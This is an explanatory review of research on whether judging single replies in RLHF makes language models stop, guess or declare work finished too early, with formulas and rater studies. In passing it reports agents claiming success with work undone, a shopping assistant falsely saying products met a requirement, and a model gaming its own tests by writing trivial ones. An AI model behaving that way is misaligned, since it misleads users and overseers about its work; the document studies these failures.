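# How short-horizon preference judgments bias models against deferred, open-ended or unfinished work

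## How models are trained on judgments of single responses

Large language models, which run chatbots and coding agents such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn part of their behaviour from judgments of their own output. A rater reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one, and training then makes similar replies more likely. This judgment is called a preference comparison, and the training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters usually judge single, self-contained replies before the conversation continues or anyone acts on the answer. Some researchers suspect that this practice teaches models premature closure, which means ending, answering or resolving something when it would have been better to continue, ask or leave it open. For example, a chatbot may guess what an unclear question meant, or a coding agent may report success with part of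 the work undone. Several other features of training could produce the same behaviour, so distinguishing the causes requires some detail about how judgments change what a model does.

### From a comparison to a habit

A freshly pretrained model has learned only to continue text, and nothing in particular makes it stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large base model named George W. Bush, then went on to an Arizona senator, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, an open model with the further training that chatbots receive, answered in two sentences and stopped. Models have to learn to stop, but there is disagreement about what teaches them where to do so.

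OpenAI set the pattern for this further training with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote good replies to sample requests, and the base model learned to imitate these replies. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine model replies to the same request, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Finally, the language model generated replies to some 31,000 requests, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm shifted the language model towards replies that score higher.

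The link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

For example, a user might write, "Suggest a book for my daughter." Reply A recommends five novels, and reply B asks how old she is. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same figure, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices. Each choice carries a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it, which here is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Training tries to make the total penalty small. If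 73 raters in 100 prefer the list of novels, the gap between the two scores settles close to 1.

The last stage of training can magnify a modest score gap of 1. Lambert gives the standard objective as the expected score minus a constant, β, times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. A model that exactly maximises this objective multiplies the starting odds between two replies by $e$ raised to the score gap divided by β. If these are the only two replies available, the model began by giving each equally often, and β is 0.2, even odds become about 148 to 1. The question almost disappears, although 27 raters in 100 preferred it. With β at 0.5, the model would still ask about one time in eight. Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum, but a mild majority among raters can still lead the model to give the preferred reply almost every time. Some methods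 skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, using the same underlying objective.

The comparisons also record less than the raters know. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes an eight-point scale on which early raters recorded how strongly they preferred one reply. Developers then reduced these ratings to a win or a loss. A reply can win without being good, as long as it is better than the alternatives on the screen. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that a single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste. Any value in leaving a matter open can be outweighed by these other qualities.

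### Three horizons

People who call such judgments "short-horizon" may mean any of three things, which differ in practice. The rated span is how much of the work the rater sees before judging, which may be a clip, one reply, a whole conversation or a whole task. The rater's foresight is how far beyond that span the rater considers consequences. The training horizon is how far back in a sequence of actions the algorithm assigns credit for a later reward.

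Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison and were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. The algorithm nevertheless optimized for reward well beyond the length of a clip. In the robot tasks, a clip lasted only 15 to 60 time steps, but future reward was discounted by a factor of 0.995 per step, so a reward 200 steps away kept 37 percent of its weight. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, one robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. All this assumes that raters judge the reward earned within the clip (its partial return) and not how much the choices shown lower the best result still attainable (its regret). The parallel with chatbots is limited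 because Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their tasks, so their agents could not finish early, whereas a language model's output includes the point at which it stops.

Training can use a short horizon even when the judgments it relies on are far-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cuts the training horizon to a single step, so each action gets credit only for its own reward, not for anything that happens later. An overseer adds an approval score for how much the action seems to improve future prospects, without looking at what actually followed. An agent trained this way can still learn to prepare, because the overseer rewards preparation, but only in ways the overseer understands. A useful step that looks pointless to the overseer earns no approval, so Farquhar and colleagues accept that their agents will miss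 some very good strategies.

Rating a longer span does not guarantee good foresight either. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop in which a language model, standing in for a customer, rated the service at the end of the interaction. In one example the customer wanted 8K resolution, which none of the three products had, but the assistant trained on such ratings claimed that two of them did. The rater could draw on the conversation, but it gave its rating before the disappointment that followed the purchase.

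Ordinary RLHF limits two of the horizons to a single reply, namely what the rater judges and what the reward reflects. It doesn't fix how far ahead the rater looks. InstructGPT's raters judged one reply, and each reinforcement learning episode ended once the reply was scored, so later turns couldn't affect its reward. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) treats this setup as the special case of a one-turn conversation, and *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes how later methods extended training to whole conversations. Raters do see the earlier turns when a request comes late in a long exchange. Some projects collect a comparison at every turn and continue from the chosen reply, so the rater learns what a choice led to just after recording it.

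The set-up allows raters to think ahead. A rater who imagines someone giving those five novels to a four-year-old may well prefer the reply that asks a question. So the criticism of single-reply judgments is largely about how often and how well raters think ahead.

### What the claim predicts

If judging replies one at a time does teach premature closure, four things should follow:

1. Stories resolve too soon. Models settle the conflict or explain the mystery before the story has made use of it.
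2. Ambiguous requests get a guess where a question would have served the user better.
3. Models skip preparatory steps, such as reading the relevant files or checking a plan, that have no visible result of their own.
4. Agents declare long tasks finished early. In an early stop, an agent ends its own run with budget left and required work undone or improvable.

The mechanism is clearest for ambiguous requests. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that raters who see a single turn have trouble judging the value of a clarifying question and may prefer a complete answer that presumes what the user meant. They offer this as speculation about why commercial models guess. The link is weaker for stories. A short story fits inside one reply, so the rater reads the ending along with the rest, and tidy endings alone would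 be weak evidence of a short-horizon bias. Attributing them to short-horizon judgments requires another premise, perhaps that raters prefer finished pieces to open ones, or that they see a long work one chapter at a time.

Not every model guesses instead of asking. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of when models ask for clarification, found that K2-Think V2 often worked out what the user meant but took far too many turns to do so, while GPT 4.1 came close to the best attainable score. The claim can therefore only describe a tendency, and models that ask too much are evidence against it.

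Premature closure is also different from brevity. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases in preference data, and a model can easily write eight paragraphs on the wrong guess, so word count is weak evidence of whether it settled on an answer too early.

### Rival explanations

Developers now use AI judges and automatic checks alongside human raters. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, or have an AI judge score replies against criteria written for each request. They still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data used during reinforcement learning, and a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, reproduced by ConductAtlas, mentions paid workers who help through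 "preference selection". In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning and lists material from users and human trainers among its data. The proportion of human to AI comparisons used for the latest models is not public.

The claim therefore needs testing for each kind of judge. An AI judge that receives one reply rates the same span of work as a person would. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments are consistent but more biased, so an AI judge biased toward finished-looking replies would favor them nearly every time.

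Automatic checks are a rival explanation, since they can make models stop too early with no rater involved. An agent rewarded for passing certain tests has little reason to continue once they pass. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a case where a longer training horizon made preparation worse. Their model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which carried credit from the code back to the tests, trained the model to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. Cutting the training horizon to one step removed the incentive. If models trained only on checked results stop early as often as models trained on ratings, the ratings are probably not the main cause.

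Models learn to imitate example responses before they are trained on comparisons. Lambert suggests an exercise in which a small base model trains on No Robots, a set of human-written examples. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and ends them properly. If the examples are short and never contain a question, the model may learn from them alone to treat each response as finished. Measuring the same model before and after the comparison stage would show how much that stage adds to this tendency.

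Limits on output length could have a similar effect. Replies that reach the limit are cut off, raters dislike incomplete replies, and some developers have directly penalised unfinished text. Researchers could test this by raising the limit without changing how replies are judged.

Companies' deliberate choices can also discourage models from asking questions. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. Those instructions remove from the data many of the cases in which raters would have preferred a question. A penalty per turn has a similar effect. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), on training models to draw out what users need, defines a reward for a complete conversation and subtracts a fixed amount for each turn. If that amount is high enough, the model will answer early however long the horizon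 is. Changing the instructions or the penalty while keeping the horizon fixed would isolate the effect of these choices.

A model may also lack the ability to sustain a plot, notice an ambiguity or finish the task. An easy first test is to tell it to carry on. If it then does the work properly, it had the ability.

Most of these checks rule out one rival explanation at a time. A comparison that changes only the horizon of the judgment can rule out several together. Two copies of the same model train on the same requests and candidate replies, with the same judge, algorithm and number of steps. The judge scores each reply immediately for one copy, but waits to see the later turns or the outcome for the other. If the copy with the later judgments wraps up early less often, the example texts, the length limit and the model's ability cannot explain the difference, because both copies share them.

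Two experiments resemble this design. Zhang and colleagues compared labels based only on the conversation so far with labels assigned after a simulated user answered the model's question and the model replied. Training on the later labels improved answers by 4 to 5 percent on a standard accuracy measure, across three base models. Liang and colleagues trained the same shopping assistant on ratings given either before or after a simulated outcome. Satisfaction rose during training in both cases, but the customer's actual benefit rose only with the later ratings and fell below zero with the earlier ones.

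Both experiments used simulated users. They show that later judgments can change what a model does, but not that early judgments made commercial models the way they are. Even a model that guesses only because its example texts never contained a question would start asking questions once the labels rewarded it. Testing whether early judgments are the cause would require training records that show whether closure increases during the comparison stage, and whether it increases more when the judge sees less.

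## What a judgment of a fragment can and cannot convey

Reward-learning researchers have proposed formulas for how a person scores a fragment of work, including how much the person considers what comes next. One group has tested such formulas on people. Most of this research concerns simulated vehicles and grid worlds, so applying it to chatbots takes some care.

### Three ways to score a segment

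A segment is a piece of a longer sequence of states and actions. In chess, a state is a position and an action is a move. In a conversation, the state is everything written so far and the action is the model's next reply. Each action has a reward, $r$, which measures how good the action is in itself. The three models of a rater below all use the Bradley-Terry formula and differ only in the score that goes into it.

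Christiano and colleagues used the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the segment. For a segment σ of $T$ steps,

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

This formula doesn't depend on what happens after the segment ends. It also assumes that raters don't care when things happen within the segment. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random.

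Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the total reward that the best possible play would earn from there on. If actions have predictable results, then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_T)\right]$$

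The first term is what the agent could still have earned when the segment began. The bracketed part is what it did earn plus what it can still earn afterwards, so regret is the amount it lost through its choices. An agent that plays perfectly has zero regret, even in a terrible position. Knox and colleagues adjust the formula for tasks that involve chance, so that a lottery ticket can count as a bad purchase even if it wins.

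Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add the rater's own estimate of the end state to the partial return:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $V$ has no star because it is whatever the rater believes will follow, right or wrong.

Knox and colleagues show how partial return and regret can disagree with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one clip the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a crash is likely at the start but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a scrape costs 1, a crash costs 100, and a scrape was the best result the escaping car could still achieve. The scores are then as follows (for regret, lower is better):

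| Clip | Partial return | Regret | Reward plus end-state value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A rater who judges by partial return picks the car that is about to crash, because the crash happens after the clip ends. Either of the other two formulas would lead the rater to pick the car that escaped, and Knox and colleagues suspect most readers would pick it too.

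Partial return also doesn't measure progress. In another of their examples, each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away both have a partial return of −2, but their regrets are 0 and 4. Preparatory work is similar. A coding agent that opens the right file has done about as much work as one that opens the wrong file, and the difference only shows up later.

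Regret can rank two segments differently from reward plus end-state value when the segments start in different places. A chess player who defends a lost position perfectly has no regret but still ends up in a poor position. This difference rarely matters for chatbots, because raters usually compare replies to the same prompt. Both replies then have the same starting value, so the two measures rank them the same way as long as the rater values the end states correctly. It matters more whether the rater counts the position in which each reply leaves the conversation.

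If nothing follows the reply, as with a complete short story, even that question disappears and all three formulas agree.

### How people compare segments

To find out which formula describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants learned a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the game. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After practicing the game, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments.

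Knox and colleagues dropped 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. They scored how well each formula predicted these preferences, using the average of the loss used to train reward models, where lower is better. Random guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57.

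They also fitted a weight to each part of the regret formula. With the weight on the rewards inside the segment set to 1, the end state got 0.94 and the start state −0.53. Pure partial return would give both states a weight of 0, and pure regret would give them 1 and −1. So the participants cared about where a segment ended almost as much as about what happened in it, but they made only about half the allowance for a bad start that regret calls for. This mixed formula had a loss of 0.55, still not very far from guessing. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because participants could also mark two segments as equally good, and every formula has a loss of at least 0.69 on such an answer.

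We can infer little about ordinary clips from the size of the gap between partial return and regret, because Knox and colleagues deliberately picked many pairs on which the two formulas disagree. The direction of the gap looks more reliable, since among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a correlation of about 0.3.

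Raters showed signs of foresight in earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, even though the researchers told them to judge only what they saw. In the racing game Enduro, an agent seldom passes another car by random exploration, so it learns slowly from the game's score. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their choices did better than a standard algorithm trained on the game's score.

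Marklund and Van Roy cite a different result from the same paper as evidence of foresight. In the robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than agents given the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. But a program produced those labels by comparing only the reward inside each clip, so the raters' foresight can't explain the result, and Enduro is better evidence of it.

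This result may not fully carry over to people who rate chatbots. The participants in the van study could see the whole map, knew what everything was worth and had passed a test on the rules. A chatbot rater usually doesn't know who the user is or what they would say next. The study shows that people count the future when they can see it, but not that they do so when they have to imagine it. Knox and colleagues also expect training and the rating interface to change how people compare segments.

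### When a short fragment misleads

A short rated span does not by itself cause bias. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, raters who judge by regret supply enough information to recover the best behaviour from segments of any length, even a single step. In their simulations, which used 30 small grid worlds and segments of 1 to 20 steps, longer segments led to clearly better results when the simulated raters judged by partial return, but length made little or no difference when they judged by regret.

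Bias can enter if the rater ignores what the fragment leads to. Suppose an agent can finish a task immediately at a cost of 10, or take two smaller steps that also finish it. The longer route is better if the smaller steps cost 4 each, and worse if they cost 6 each. A rater who compares single steps by cost alone prefers a smaller step in both cases, so if the rater never makes a mistake, the comparisons don't reveal which route is better. Knox and colleagues use a similar example to prove that partial return can fail to identify the best behaviour. Ignoring the future favours whichever option looks best within the fragment, which in this example means continuing rather than stopping early.

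A rater can also look ahead and get the future wrong. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot on a grid with a treasure to its right. One rater prefers to see the robot go left, wrongly believing that the grid wraps around and that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. If the learning algorithm assumes that this rater judges by regret and knows the map, it assigns reward to going left itself, and the robot then drives into the wall.

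Adding a separate term for the rater's beliefs can fix this in principle. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two raters who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 by 5 grid, one of whom believed the grid wrapped around. Their method recovered the same goal from both sets of choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward scale.

It would be hard to separate a rater's goals from their beliefs in this way using single chatbot replies. A rater might want users to get good answers but wrongly believe that users hate being asked anything. To tell the goal from the belief, the algorithm needs comparisons in which the same action or the same end state appears in different combinations. But a given reply always leads to the same next state, which is the conversation with that reply added. The algorithm can therefore learn only the sum of the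 goal and belief terms, so the rater's mistake becomes part of the score.

Finally, an algorithm may misinterpret a rater's sound choice. Marklund and Van Roy give an example in which one action earns 0 but happens to lead to a state worth 1, and another earns 0.5 but happens to lead to a state worth −1. The rater sensibly prefers a total of 1 to −0.5. If such pairs are common enough in the data, an algorithm that assumes the choice reflects partial return will assign the first action a higher reward than the second. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids this problem in its simulations by comparing complete trajectories, but this makes it harder to tell which step was responsible for the outcome.

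### What this means for RLHF

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that this last kind of misreading may do little harm in chatbots, even though their developers generally assumed partial return. They examined the training of InstructGPT, ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other models, which in each case treats one reply as the segment and gives no weight to later turns. They call this an unexplained decision, since conversations continue and a reply can affect everything after it.

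If raters judge by partial return, the reward model learns how good each reply looks on its own, and the language model learns to maximise that. A clarifying question will then lose to a plausible guess, however useful the question is.

The same procedure, run on the same data, is much better justified if raters judge by regret. The reward model's scores then estimate the negative of regret, called the optimal advantage, which already includes the consequences of each reply. The best reply at any point has an advantage of zero, and every other reply has a negative one. A model that picks the highest-scoring reply at every turn therefore also makes the best choices for the whole conversation. Giving weight to later turns would not change those choices, because the best achievable total from any later point is zero.

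On this reading, RLHF can teach a model to act for the long term even though its training horizon is a single reply, because the raters take later consequences into account. (Training on an overseer's approval of single steps relies on the overseer's foresight in the same way.) But this requires raters to judge by regret, and Knox and colleagues' evidence that they do comes from the delivery van experiment. Raters must also know what the best continuation would be. If the model will make poor use of the answer to a question, a rater who imagines an ideal follow-up will overrate the question. Knox and colleagues also note that a model trained over longer horizons could improve from the long-term outcomes it actually experiences.

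Lengthening the horizon creates another problem, which directly affects when a model stops. In a task with a reward of -1 per step, the best plan is to reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 to the reward for every step would make it best never to finish. But this change adds the same amount to two segments of equal length, so a rater who compares their partial returns makes the same choices as before. The algorithm therefore can't learn from these comparisons whether finishing is good or bad.

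This problem arose in the delivery study. In the first round of data, both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before the game ended. Trained on these 1,437 preferences, an algorithm that assumed preferences reflect partial return drove far worse than random, scoring −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. An algorithm that assumed they reflect regret scored 0.999. Once Knox and colleagues added pairs in which one segment ended sooner, both algorithms drove almost perfectly.

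A chatbot trained to maximise its total score over a conversation could have the same problem. Because only the differences between scores matter, two replies that score 2 and 1 might just as well score −1 and −2. If scores are positive, each extra turn adds to the total and the model gains by prolonging the conversation, but if they are negative, it gains by ending the conversation as soon as it can. Ordinary RLHF avoids this because it gives each reply exactly one score.

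In a preprint of the 2024 paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) tested how often this matters when an algorithm treats advantages as rewards. They compared that approach with picking the action with the highest advantage, in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 runs. The researchers had correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those, based on whether the agent could collect positive reward by going round in circles. Including what happens after a task ends, with a reward of zero, reduced the problem but did not remove it. This kind of bias can make an agent stop too early or too late, so it is a poor explanation for a general tendency to stop early.

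### Asking or guessing: a worked example

Suppose a user tells an assistant to "clean up this spreadsheet". The user wants tidier formatting with probability 0.6 and duplicate rows removed with probability 0.4. The assistant can guess formatting or ask. A correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Asking leads to an answer worth 0.95, minus 0.1 for the user's time and annoyance.

On the visible turn alone, the guess is worth 0.6 on average and the question −0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 0.7 gives a 67 percent chance that a rater picks the guess. If the rater also counts the next turn, the question is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, and the rater picks it about 56 percent of the time. The question then has a regret of 0 and the guess has a regret of 0.25.

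These percentages depend on the scale of the rewards. If every value were ten times larger, the ranking would stay the same, but the guess would win 99.9 percent of the short-sighted comparisons and the question would win 92 percent of the far-sighted ones.

Training then magnifies the gap, as described earlier. If the model starts out asking and guessing equally often and β is 0.2, training on the short-sighted scores leads to about 33 guesses for every question, while training on the far-sighted scores leads to about 3.5 questions for every guess.

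A rater will correctly prefer the question to the guess if they give the next turn at least 74 percent of its true value. The participants in the van study gave the end state 94 percent of the weight they gave to visible rewards, which would be enough. A rater who is too sure of what the user meant could still choose wrongly. Someone who puts the chance that the user meant formatting at 0.9 will value the guess at 0.9 and prefer it, however carefully they think about the next turn.

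On the original scale, nearly three in four raters in a mixed group would have to look ahead before the question won most comparisons, because the short-sighted raters have the stronger preference.

So far the example has assumed that a wrong guess is the end of the matter. In practice the user can often reply, "No, I meant the duplicate rows." Suppose that correcting a wrong guess costs $c$ and then leads to the same answer worth 0.95. Guessing is now worth

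$$0.6 + 0.4\,(0.95 - c) = 0.98 - 0.4c$$

This is more than 0.85 whenever $c$ is below 0.325. A correction can therefore be three times as much trouble for the user as a question and guessing will still be the better choice, because the user has to answer a question every time but correct a guess only when it is wrong.

| What the rater counts | Guess | Question | Chance that the guess wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
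| Visible turn only | 0.60 | −0.10 | 67% |
| Next turn, no correction possible | 0.60 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Next turn, correction costs 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Next turn, correction costs 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 48% |

Judging only the visible turn leaves out the chance to correct a guess and the answer that follows a question, so it undervalues both replies. It undervalues the question by 0.95 and the guess by at most 0.38.

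More generally, if the likeliest meaning has probability $p$, guessing is better whenever

$$c < \frac{0.1 + 0.05p}{1-p}$$

With two equally likely meanings the limit is 0.25, and with four it is 0.15. The time and effort a correction takes vary much more than that between tasks. If the assistant only changed some formatting, the user can undo it in seconds. If it deleted rows and saved over the only copy, or worked for an hour on the wrong version, a correction may take more effort than the answer was worth. How often a model guesses is therefore a poor measure of premature closure unless the count also reflects the time and effort lost to wrong guesses.

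## Experiments on raters and rating interfaces

The spreadsheet example assumed a rater who weighs costs and benefits sensibly and differs from other raters only in foresight. Real raters also react to how a reply looks, and they often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 10,000 pairs of replies from the MultiPref dataset, in which four people judged each pair. On about 39 percent of the pairs, the raters split over which reply was better, not counting pairs where nobody felt strongly. When raters are this divided, a surface feature that sways a few of them can decide which reply wins.

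### Length

In early studies, RLHF made replies longer, whereas it should have made them shorter if judging one reply at a time simply taught models to stop early. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained small open models in three settings. The comparisons came from human raters for general questions, from user upvotes for technical questions, and from an automatic procedure for dialogues. After training, the average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) for general questions, from 203 to 257 for technical questions, and from 59 to 94 for dialogues.

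To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped replies into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. For general questions, improvement within the bands accounted for only 2 percent of the total gain, compared with 27 percent for dialogues and 53 percent for technical questions. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded replies only for being close to a target length. On general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary RLHF. Length can't fully explain these preferences, however, because picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave longer text than the length formula did but won only 48 percent of comparisons.

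The human raters only mildly preferred longer answers, choosing the longer answer to a general question 55.7 percent of the time. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would learn a score gap of about 0.23. With β at 0.2, training would turn even odds into about 3 to 1 in favour of the longer answer. The actual reward model relied heavily on length. Among replies to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72, although it predicted the raters' choices only 61.5 percent of the time.

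The bias toward longer answers was partly fixable even in 2023. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the technical comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often, the average answer shrank to 148 tokens, and AI judges preferred the resulting model to the ordinary one 57 percent of the time. The same fix left the reward model for general questions barely better than chance. These results from small 2023 models are a poor guide to how long-winded current models are, but they do show that preference training pushed models toward longer answers.

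A preference for longer replies rewards a model for writing more, which should work against stories and explanations that end too soon. But it also counts against clarifying questions, which usually take a line or two, and would do so even if every rater thought carefully about the next turn. So the suspected bias has to be towards replies that look complete rather than short ones.

### Structure and vagueness

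In ordinary data, longer replies also tend to contain more, so a preference for length may be a preference for content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest about the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of replies that differed mainly in that feature. Four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges also chose between such pairs.

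Bharadwaj and colleagues measure skew, the share of pairs in which a judge picks the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, the share in which a model's choice conflicts with that of the human majority. The models picked the more structured version 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier one 60.1 percent. Averaged over all five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs.

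The preference for structured replies seems to come from people. Reward models were least miscalibrated on this feature, at about 15 percent. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, raters chose the structured reply 65.5 percent of the time when only one of the two was structured.

When one reply was specific and the other vague, reward models chose the vague one far more often than people did, and they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. In one example pair about the benefits of exercise, the specific reply says that exercise reduces visceral fat and explains how this lowers the risk of diabetes. The vague reply says that exercise helps with weight, body composition, health and well-being, without explaining any of these effects. It may score well because it mentions more benefits.

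With the content held fixed, human choices correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated features (−0.12 on average), while a strong reward model's choices correlated positively (+0.36). Part of the bias towards complete-looking replies therefore seems to arise when a reward model generalises from the ratings, and showing raters more of the work would not necessarily remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias without changing the rated span, by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version lost. This lowered average miscalibration to 32.5 percent and narrowed the gap between human and model skew from 20.5 to 10.0 points.

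None of these pairs matched a finished reply with an unfinished one, so it is still an inference that raters reward the appearance of completeness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gives this inference some support. It tested how much different kinds of error lower a rater's overall score. Factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it, but much less than other faults did. The researchers suspected that raters form a quick first impression, which then influences their judgment of specific errors.

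### Expressions of uncertainty

A reply can also seem finished because it sounds confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave an open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one should win 99.7 percent of comparisons.

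The comparisons used to train that reward model show a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of the chosen texts and 5.02 percent of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones. They didn't favour emphatic texts over plain ones, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt, not in favour of certainty. Some of this bias may be justified, since the counts don't control for accuracy and a writer who hedges may well have a worse answer.

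Zhou and colleagues also made a comparison that can separate the effects of RLHF from those of imitation, using three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one trained on example replies and one trained with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the reverse. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between its base and chat versions, although the chat versions had been through both kinds of training. This is fairly good evidence that RLHF itself affects at least how confident a model sounds. It is weaker evidence that RLHF affects whether a model asks questions, because a model can hedge and still guess.

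The tone of a guess affects whether the user corrects it. In a trivia game with 25 participants, people relied on emphatic answers nearly 90 percent of the time and on plain answers almost as often, but when an answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90 percent of the time. A user who gets a plainly worded guess therefore has little reason to suspect that the model was unsure. In the spreadsheet example, guessing was often the better choice because the user could easily correct a mistake, but the user has to notice the mistake first.

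### What the rater sees

The most direct way to test the effect of a short rated span is to show raters more of the conversation. *Beyond Turing* (2019) did this with conversations from four datasets. Raters judged a system's reply either from the conversation so far or with the user's next message added. They agreed with each other much more when they could see the next message. Without it, they overrated replies about twice as often as they underrated them, relative to the quality indicated by the user's response.

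So raters do judge replies more favorably before anyone has responded to them. But if they overrate every reply by the same amount, training is unaffected. Not seeing the response would create a bias towards premature closure only if it raised the ratings of guesses more than those of questions, and *Beyond Turing* did not compare the two.

Hiding the earlier part of a conversation has a similar effect. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), raters who saw none of the earlier dialogue gave more positive ratings, apparently because they made assumptions about what the user had asked for. The rating format also matters. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that people who scored replies separately sometimes contradicted people who ranked the same replies side by side. Those who ranked them wrote more about how the two replies differed, and one complained that the losing reply was "a bit unnatural".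 Side-by-side comparison may therefore draw attention to small differences in style.

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared rating a conversation after every turn with rating it at the end, and found that each method succeeded in some cases and failed in others. Rating every turn encourages raters to notice small differences, while rating at the end can better capture qualities that only emerge over the whole conversation.

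Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, collected judgments of both single turns and whole conversations, using long conversations that mixed text and images. Some conversations had plausible, high-scoring turns but drifted from what the user wanted and left out key steps. This is close to what the short-horizon account predicts about preparatory work, though the evidence is correlations between scores, not the results of training a model on them. They also found that AI judges agreed with people about 60 percent of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations. Replacing human raters with AI therefore loses the most accuracy on judgments that require a longer view.

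### How people rate clarifying questions

Few studies have directly measured how human raters score a clarifying question against an immediate answer. Even fewer seem to have compared unfinished drafts with finished ones in controlled experiments. Zhang and colleagues designed a method for human annotators to label responses based on later turns, but tested it only with simulated users.

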